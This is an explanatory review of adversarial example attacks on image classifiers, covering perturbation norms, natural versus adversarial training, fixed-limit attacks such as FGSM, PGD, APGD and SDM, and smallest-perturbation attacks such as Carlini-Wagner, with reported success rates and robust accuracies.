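# Comparing adversarial example attacks on naturally and adversarially trained image classifiers: success rates and perturbation sizes

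## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the two ways of training

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. An attack is a method for finding such alterations. Researchers compare both attacks and networks by how often the attacks succeed and how large a change they need. Most networks learn only from unaltered images, which is called natural training. Adversarial training instead uses images that an attack has altered, and attacks on the resulting networks succeed less often or need larger changes.

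Research on adversarial examples began in two separate lines of work. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, studied an attacker who edits malicious PDF files until a malware detector fails to flag them. They also tried their method on handwritten digits. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library from the same group, repeats that demonstration, in which the attack alters a 3 step by step until a simple linear classifier labels it a 7. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They reported finding one, hard to tell from the original by eye, for every image they tried on every network they studied. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial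 Examples*, proposed an explanation for these examples and an attack fast enough to use during training.

### From pixels to a label

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Researchers usually rescale these numbers from the 0–255 range used in image files to 0–1, so one step of brightness is 1/255.

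Three image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, each 784 pixels. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each is a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, represented by 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has much larger images and, in its usual form, 1,000 classes.

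The network passes the list through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit z. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the largest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the largest logit. Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is cat.

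Training the network and attacking it both require a single number that measures how wrong it is on an image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. If the image shows a cat, the network's probability of 0.67 for cat gives a loss of −log 0.67, or about 0.4. The loss would be 0 if the network assigned cat a probability of 1, and it grows without bound as that probability approaches 0.

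### What the gradient tells an attacker

A gradient is a list of slopes. In training, the slopes that matter are those of the loss with respect to the network's weights, because the weights are what training changes. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the slopes with respect to the image. For CIFAR-10 this gives 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image. A positive number means that raising the value raises the loss, a negative number means that lowering it does, and the magnitude gives the rate. For a small perturbation δ (the list of changes added to the image x), the effects simply add up:

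L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope for value i. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield all the slopes together. The approximation holds only near x, which is why stronger attacks move a little, recompute the gradient and move again.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation rests on the sum in that formula. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the output increases the output by εmn. With ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, that is about 96m, while the same shift in a single input moves the output by about 0.03m. The total is large because thousands of changes, each too small to notice on its own, push the output the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

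Random changes to an image mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations that they computed from the network itself were about a sixteenth the size of the noise and reduced accuracy to zero.

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. In the white-box setting, the attacker has both the weights and the architecture. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defended this assumption as conservative but also realistic, since an attacker without access can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real target. The white-box setting is also useful for judging a network because a failed attack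 can't be explained by the attacker not knowing the weights.

### Two search problems

An image x + δ is an adversarial example for x if the network gives it a wrong label, every pixel value is between 0 and 1, and δ is small. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label counts as success. The requirement that δ be small can be formulated in two ways.

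A fixed-limit attack starts from a perturbation limit ε, which many papers call the budget, and looks for the worst error within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. Biggio and colleagues posed their problem in this form, but with a detector's score instead of the loss and a maximum distance instead of ε. They didn't stop at the first success because a defender can easily catch a sample that only just crosses the detector's boundary by moving the threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore continues until the detector is confidently wrong.

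A smallest-perturbation attack leaves the size open and makes it the thing to minimise:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the label of x + δ differing from y

Szegedy and colleagues started from a targeted version of this problem. They noted that solving it exactly is hard in general, so they used an approximation.

If the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label has size d, then an adversarial example exists within every limit of d or more and within no limit below d. An exact answer to the smallest-perturbation problem would therefore also solve the fixed-limit problem for every limit. However, real attacks rarely give exact answers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) that the distance an attack returns is only an upper bound on the true smallest distance. Similarly, when a fixed-limit attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist within the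 limit.

The fixed-limit problem also has the drawback that the loss is only a proxy for misclassification, which is what the attacker wants. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees a wrong label, since the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have more. A loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct label. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong. For example, an image on which the correct class has probability 0.40 and a rival has 0.45 is misclassified with a loss of 0.92. If the correct class has 0.35 and the other nine share the rest equally, the label is right even though the loss is higher, at 1.05. An attack can therefore raise the loss and still fail to find a misclassified image that exists within its limit.

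### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Both problems need a definition of ‖δ‖, and four are in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes, ignoring their signs. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any value. The table gives all four norms for two perturbations of a toy image with four values, and for a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image.

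| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 in all 3,072 values | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The two toy perturbations are equally large in ℓ2. By ℓ1 the second is larger, and by ℓ∞ it is smaller.

Papers also differ in how they count ℓ0 in colour images. Carlini and Wagner counted a pixel once if any of its three colour values changed. Counting each colour value separately can give up to three for the same pixel. Carlini and Wagner also warned that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

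Researchers have settled on the following reference limits for three of the norms, as listed by Scionis and colleagues. The ℓ0 norm has no equally established benchmark.

| Dataset | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

(Some papers keep pixels on the 0–255 scale and write the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ limit as ε = 8.)

Each of these limits allows perturbations that another rules out. The last perturbation in the first table just meets the ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, but its ℓ2 length is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 limit, and its ℓ1 size is eight times the ℓ1 limit. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about 2.3/255. However, changing a single value by 0.5 is within both the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 limits but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A success rate at ℓ2 = 0.5 and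 a success rate at ℓ∞ = 8/255 therefore measure different things, even for the same network.

### Natural and adversarial training

Natural training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images with respect to the weights, then moves the weights a short distance against the gradient. This is repeated many thousands of times. The procedure does not account for images that are close to the training images but not among them.

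Adversarial training adds them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the fixed-limit attack again. For each batch, the procedure holds the weights fixed and attacks every image. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the limit. On CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, within a limit of 8/255. The outer update then computes the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

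The outer update treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this, because it implies that the gradient computed at the worst-case perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since the networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice. An inner attack of k steps also multiplies the running time by k + 1, so training with seven steps takes eight times as long.

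If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss were small enough on every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on those images. In practice, the network learns to resist the perturbations that the inner attack finds, so a weak inner attack can leave it defenceless against stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from a one-step attack, it correctly classified 95.1% of one-step adversarial examples but 0.0% of those from PGD.

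The same architecture kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 when trained with PGD as the inner attack, compared with 3.5% after natural training. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly, fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. A narrower version lost more clean accuracy, falling from 92.7% to 79.4%, which fits the paper's finding that resisting attack takes a larger network than classifying ordinary images does.

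That loss is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with that of naturally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ category, 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 and 8.5 points for ImageNet in ℓ∞. Including only exact architectural matches barely changes these figures (7.9, 4.0 and 8.5). But Bunzel took the natural accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks, so the gaps also reflect differences in training recipe and training data. The experiment by Mądry and colleagues covers far fewer networks but is better controlled, and its loss of 7.9 points for the wide network is close to Bunzel's 7.6-point average.

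The reason robustness can reduce accuracy is less settled. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict inherently for some data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues pointed to features that help predict the label of an ordinary image but that a small perturbation can overturn. A network that stops using these features becomes harder to fool but loses some useful evidence. Neither explanation implies that accuracy must fall on every dataset. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with their one-step attack reduced the error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

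## Attacks that search within a fixed perturbation limit

A fixed-limit attack combines a search rule, which sets the direction and length of each step, with a quantity that the steps should increase, usually a loss. Researchers can change each part separately. Using a better search rule produces somewhat more adversarial examples, but on many networks using a better loss helps more.

### One signed step

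The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0, so every value with a nonzero slope moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear within the limit, no other move would raise it more. The change in loss would be Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope for value i and δᵢ is the change to that value. An ℓ∞ limit allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so each term is largest at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). A value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value further doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

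Under an ℓ2 limit, each changed pixel adds to the size of the perturbation, and the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared three targeted attacks on ImageNet while holding the total perturbation equal. The attack that used the sign of the gradient for its steps needed the most iterations.

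### Repeated steps, projection and random starts

The slopes at x are a poor guide to the loss at a distance of ε. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, therefore takes many signed steps of a smaller size α, with a new gradient for each. After every step it clips the image so that no value is more than ε from the original or outside the valid pixel range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues used, has the same update but starts from a random point within the limit:

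xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π replaces an image outside the limit with the nearest one inside it. For ℓ∞, it clips each value separately. For ℓ2, it multiplies the whole perturbation δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever its length exceeds ε.

The table shows two PGD steps on an invented image with four values, using ε = 8 and α = 2, all in units of 1/255.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
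| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 100 | 3 | 200 | 254 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 0 to 11 | 192 to 208 | 246 to 255 |
| Random start | 107 | 1 | 197 | 254 |
| First gradient | 0.9 | −0.02 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After the first step | 109 | −1 | 199 | 256 |
| After projection and clipping | 108 | 0 | 199 | 255 |
| Second gradient | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After the second step | 106 | −2 | 201 | 257 |
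| After projection and clipping | 106 | 0 | 201 | 255 |

The first step moves value 1 past the perturbation limit, and projection returns it to 108. Values 2 and 4 stay within 8 of their originals but leave the valid pixel range, so clipping returns them to 0 and 255. The slope of value 1 then changes sign, so the second step moves the value back toward its original, which a one-step attack can't do. After two steps the perturbation is (6, −3, 1, 1).

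A single run of PGD might end at a poor local maximum, so attackers often repeat it from several random starts and keep any success. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, even though the end points were far apart. The losses were also much lower on adversarially trained networks than on naturally trained ones. They conjectured from these results that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and therefore that a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks.

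That evidence is about cross-entropy loss, which is only a proxy for misclassification, so a search that reliably reaches the highest loss may still miss adversarial examples.

### APGD: letting the attack choose its step size

PGD also requires the user to choose the step size α. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not lead to a higher final loss. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of a PGD attack's strength.

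Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls. It checks progress at fixed points in the run, which come closer together towards the end. With 100 iterations, their formula puts these checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
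- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best point found so far, because small steps help most near a good candidate. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the large early steps. The user sets only the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without this carry-over) on 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. On most of the other 11, the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspected that gradients on these networks are misleading, so that PGD with huge steps works as a kind of informed random search.

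### Choosing what to maximise

Cross-entropy has a weakness that no step size can fix. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the slopes of the logits:

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇zᵢ

If the network is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every weight is close to 0. A signed step uses only the gradient's sign, so small weights are harmless unless limited numerical precision rounds them to zero. The gradient is then zero, and the step leaves the image unchanged.

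Ozbulak and colleagues analysed the same effect in targeted attacks. A targeted attack raises the probability of the chosen wrong class, so its gradient fades once that probability is high, and by then the attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack on a confidently classified image, the gradient is already small at the first step.

Two other losses compare the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner used the difference between the largest wrong logit and the correct one, max z_wrong − z_y, which is positive exactly when the network mislabels the image. Croce and Hein divided this by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits and called the result the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

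DLR = (max z_wrong − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The table compares all three losses on the earlier example, where the logits are 2 for cat (the correct class), 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and on the same logits multiplied by 10 and by 200.

| Logits | Weights in the cross-entropy gradient | Difference of logits | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | −0.33, 0.24, 0.09 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | −0.00005, 0.00005, 0.000000002 | −10 | −0.5 |
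| 400, 200, 0 | 0, 0, 0 (in single precision) | −200 | −0.5 |

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. The rescaled network gives every image the same label as before and so has the same adversarial examples, which means an attack's success shouldn't depend on the scale. Rescaling doesn't change the DLR loss. It changes the size of the difference of logits but not the direction of its gradient, so only an extreme rescaling could interfere with an attack that uses it.

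A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues shows how much the choice of loss can affect measured robustness. The network classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with cross-entropy left its robust accuracy at 78.94% for every step size, so the network looked almost immune. When PGD used the difference of logits instead, robust accuracy fell to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also revealed much of the network's vulnerability.

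Averaged over the 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the search rule. These are the robust accuracies in percent, where lower means a stronger attack, for APGD and for the PGD version that most often did best:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with carry-over, step ε/4 | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

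Switching from PGD to APGD lowers average robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowers it by 4.4 to 5.5. However, much of the second drop comes from a few networks. Atzmon's network and one by Pang and colleagues, whose robust accuracy fell from 85.72% to 0.53%, account for about 2.9 of the 4.4 points between cross-entropy and the difference of logits for PGD. Cross-entropy worked best on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where PGD left robust accuracy at 44.81% with cross-entropy, 45.77% with the difference of logits and 46.30% with DLR. Cross-entropy also did better than DLR on all nine randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested. These networks can give the same image different labels on different runs, so an attack needs to push the probability of the correct class well down, which cross-entropy rewards.

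A fourth loss is the difference between probabilities, p_wrong − p_y, where p_wrong is the largest probability of any wrong class. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* and showed that its gradient is a weighted combination of two cross-entropy gradients, one moving away from the correct class and the other towards the most probable wrong class. They tested the four losses on 29 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, and this one gave the lowest robust accuracy on all of them. Its lead over the next best loss was usually a few tenths of a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet with APGD.

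### High-loss failures and SDM

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, began with two altered versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, the attack took probability away from the correct class but spread it over several rivals, so the correct class still led with 30.25% to the strongest rival's 20.24%. The attack failed, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class had 34.74% but one rival had 57.45%, so the attack succeeded even though its loss was lower, at 1.057. Both losses fall in the range where cross-entropy does not determine the label.

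To find out how common this is, they attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and three other attacks and counted the images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded. They list counts for three networks, with 173 to 215 such images in each comparison. Across all their settings, they put the incidence at 1.5% to 3%. PGD's failed images had a loss 0.10 to 0.20 higher on average than the other attacks' successful ones. Because this is an average, some of the failures may not have had the higher loss, so the incidence may be somewhat overstated.

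The Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) attack changes its loss as it runs. It divides its iterations into cycles of five stages, and each stage has a set number of signed steps. A run of 500 iterations has four cycles with 25 steps per stage.

1. The first stage lowers p_y. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the cross-entropy gradient, so signed steps move exactly as PGD does.
2. From the second stage on, SDM maximises a ratio. While the image is still correctly classified, stage n uses (p_wrong − p_y) / (p_wrong − p₍ₙ₎), where p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-largest probability of any class, plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero.
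3. Once the image is misclassified, the denominator changes form so that a higher ratio still means a larger p_wrong and a smaller p₍ₙ₎.

In stage 2, until the attack succeeds, the second-largest probability is p_wrong itself. The denominator is then the constant, and signed steps follow the plain difference of probabilities that Xie and colleagues had used. Stage 3 resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits. Stages 4 and 5 lower the probabilities of the next rival classes, which concentrates probability on the strongest one. Because every stage works with probabilities, SDM can still have the rounding problem on a very confident network.

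Liu and colleagues ran SDM against PGD, APGD and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, an algorithm for finding small perturbations that they modified to stay within a fixed limit. The target was a ResNet-34, a common image network with 34 layers, which they trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways: by plain adversarial training and by three later variants called MART, HAT and LOAT. These are the success rates in percent at 8/255:

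| Attack | Plain | MART | HAT | LOAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 | 46.91 | 45.10 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.28 | 53.70 | 50.63 | 49.28 |
| APGD | 57.28 | 49.37 | 47.66 | 45.96 |
| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 | 52.92 | 51.04 |

PGD and SDM both took 500 steps of 2/255, so the main difference between them is the loss function. SDM's loss raises the success rate by 2.24 points (224 test images) on the plainly trained network and by about 6 points on the other three. The reported overlaps between the attacks imply that SDM succeeded on every image where PGD or APGD did. PGD and Carlini–Wagner have almost the same success rate on the plainly trained network, but each succeeded on more than 150 images that the other missed.

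More PGD steps would not have closed the gap, since SDM with only 10 iterations reached 56.87% on the plain network and 52.78% on the MART network, both higher than PGD after 500. Dividing the same 10 iterations between SDM's first two stages alone gave 55.10% and 48.22%, so the later stages seem to contribute substantially, at least in short runs. However, Liu and colleagues chose these divisions by their success on the same networks, although with 20 or more iterations the alternatives they tried differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

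The lead over APGD is harder to interpret. APGD's rates stay within about a point of PGD's on all four networks, which suggests that APGD was run with cross-entropy. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that SDM led APGD by an average of 2.80 points when APGD used cross-entropy and 1.57 points when it used DLR. Neither paper compares SDM with the attack of Xie and colleagues, which also starts with a single probability and then moves to the difference, so it is still unclear how much SDM improves on the best earlier choice of loss.

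### What the success rates count

These rates include images that the network misclassified before any attack. Liu and colleagues' 2026 results for ImageNet include a row for no attack, with "success rates" of 21.38% to 48.76%. In 2025, Liu and colleagues more accurately called the same measure the error rate. It equals 100% minus robust accuracy, so SDM's 58.79% means that the network still classified 41.21% of the test images correctly.

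This affects comparisons between networks, but not between attacks on the same network, since those all start with the same errors. In the 2025 paper, a plainly trained network had an error rate of 9.75% without attack and 55.65% under AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes APGD. The corresponding rates for a MART network were 18.87% and 52.16%. The error rates under attack differ by only 3.5 points, but among the images each network had originally classified correctly, AutoAttack succeeded on about 51% for the plain network and 41% for MART.

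### How the gaps change with the limit

The perturbation limit also affects how far apart attacks appear to be. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the plainly trained ResNet-34 at six ℓ∞ limits, with these success rates in percent:

| Limit | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD | SDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 31.53 | 32.59 | 31.81 | 33.21 |
| 8/255 | 56.55 | 56.28 | 57.28 | 58.79 |
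| 12/255 | 78.79 | 77.33 | 79.79 | 80.16 |
| 16/255 | 92.12 | 90.89 | 92.93 | 92.63 |
| 20/255 | 97.78 | 97.14 | 98.27 | 97.92 |
| 24/255 | 99.43 | 99.25 | 99.60 | 99.46 |

SDM's success rate is 1.68 percentage points higher than PGD's at 4/255. The gap peaks at 2.24 points at 8/255 and shrinks to 0.03 at 24/255, where nearly every image has so many adversarial examples within the limit that any of the four attacks finds one. APGD is ahead of SDM from 16/255 upward in Liu and colleagues' figures, although they write that SDM has the highest success rate at every limit. A ranking of attacks at 8/255 therefore may not hold at larger limits, even on the same network.

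In ℓ2, the modified Carlini–Wagner attack levels off below 100%. Its success rate on the same network is 89.11% at a limit of 1.5, 94.27% at 2.0, 94.73% at 2.5 and 94.74% at 3.0, where PGD reaches 99.99%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it levels off at 89.03%. This is probably because the original algorithm penalises large perturbations, so beyond some point the attack doesn't use the larger perturbations that a higher limit allows. The 5% of CIFAR-10 images on which it fails at 3.0 are not robust at that limit, since PGD finds adversarial examples for almost all of them.

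## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

A fixed-limit attack can enforce its constraint exactly by projecting the image back whenever a step goes outside the limit. In the smallest-perturbation problem, the constraint is that the network mislabels x + δ. No simple formula describes the region of mislabelled images, and projecting onto it would mean finding the nearest mislabelled image, which is the original problem.

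Attacks also can't follow the slope of the predicted label, because the label changes only at the boundary between classes and its slope is zero everywhere else. They therefore use a smoother function instead, usually a difference of logits. They must both change the label and keep the perturbation small, but steps that bring an image closer to a wrong label usually also take it further from the original. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

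The attacks in this section differ mainly in how they balance the two aims.

| Attack | Method | Norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L-BFGS | Minimises a weighted sum of size and loss, for several weights | ℓ2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | The same, with a better loss | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| DeepFool | Steps to an estimated class boundary | ℓ2, ℓ∞ and others |
| FAB | The same, but stays near the original image | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
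| DDN | Changes the perturbation's length after every step | ℓ2 |
| FMN | Changes the perturbation limit after every step | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| PDPGD | Changes the weight between size and loss after every step | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| ALMA | The same, with a different rule for the weight | ℓ1, ℓ2, perceptual distances |
| σ-zero | Minimises a smooth approximation of the ℓ0 count | ℓ0 |
| APGDmin | Runs APGD with a limit that changes after every step | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |

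### Every distance is an upper bound

The distance an attack returns is only an upper bound on the smallest distance, and Carlini and Wagner note that a lower bound requires a proof.

The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, and it can be far too high. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran three attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The median ℓ2 distance was 0.96 with DeepFool and 0.61 with Carlini–Wagner, so DeepFool alone would have overstated the network's robustness by more than half. Taking the smallest distance that any of the three attacks found for each image lowered the median to 0.58. Combining attacks this way can't worsen the estimate, because no attack can find an adversarial example closer than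 the nearest one.

When two attacks run on the same network, the one that finds the smaller distance for an image is closer to the true minimum. Comparing two networks is harder, because a larger distance may mean that the network is more robust or that the attack works badly on it.

The distances from a single run also give the robustness curve. Suppose an attack returns distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 for five images, where 0 means that the network already mislabelled the image. Robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of images with a distance above ε, so it is 60% at 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. PGD would need a separate run for each limit. Because every distance is an upper bound, the estimated curve lies on or above the true one.

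### Penalty methods

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint on the label with a penalty. For a target label t, they solved

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to every pixel value lying between 0 and 1

The loss L is small when the network assigns the target label a high probability. The attack is named after the optimiser it uses, L-BFGS, in a version that keeps every value within a given range. The constant c sets how heavily the perturbation's size is penalised. The attack solves the problem again for each c it tries, and the best c is the largest one for which the network still gives the solution the target label. (The paper has "minimum c" here, apparently by mistake, since a smaller c permits larger perturbations.) The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not.

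The attack of Carlini and Wagner keeps this structure and changes the parts. Its ℓ2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(max z_other − z_t, −κ)

Here z_t is the logit of the target class and max z_other is the largest logit of any other class. The constant c now multiplies the loss, so a larger c puts more weight on misclassification.

Carlini and Wagner chose f after testing seven candidates on MNIST. With the chosen f, targeted attacks toward randomly chosen wrong labels always succeeded, at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. With cross-entropy they also always succeeded, but at an average distance of 4.35. Three candidates based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. Carlini and Wagner attribute these failures to the need for one value of c to work for the whole search. The probability of the target class is almost flat near the original image, so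 only a huge c makes the attack move at all. The probability then rises steeply, and the same c makes the attack ignore distance. For one of the probability-based candidates, the average c that worked best was about a million.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target logit must exceed the largest other logit before f stops falling. At κ = 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as the two logits are equal, so this setting is right for finding the smallest perturbation. At κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target logit leads by 5. The network then mislabels the adversarial examples more confidently, but the perturbations are larger.

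To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack searches over a new variable w instead of δ:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives about 0.98. Carlini and Wagner also tried clipping the image after every step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry over part of their previous movement. A third option, clipping inside the objective, can leave the search stuck because the slope is zero once a value is outside the range. The choice among these three methods affected the results less than the choice of loss did.

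The constant c is the hardest part to set. A linear example shows why. Suppose the original class leads the target class by m logits, and that this lead falls by g for each unit of distance in the best direction. The boundary is then at distance m/g. Before the boundary, the objective at distance s is s² + c(m − gs), which is lowest at s = cg/2. The search reaches the boundary only if cg/2 is at least m/g, and so only if

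c ≥ 2m/g²

With m = 2 and a slope of g = 4, the boundary is at 0.5 and c must be at least 0.25. With g = 2, the boundary is at 1 and c must be at least 1, so doubling the distance to the boundary quadruples the minimum c.

In this linear example, any larger c would give the same answer. On real networks, a large c makes the first steps follow the loss alone, and the attack often ends at an adversarial example further from the original image. On Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger above 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the size found with the best c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%.

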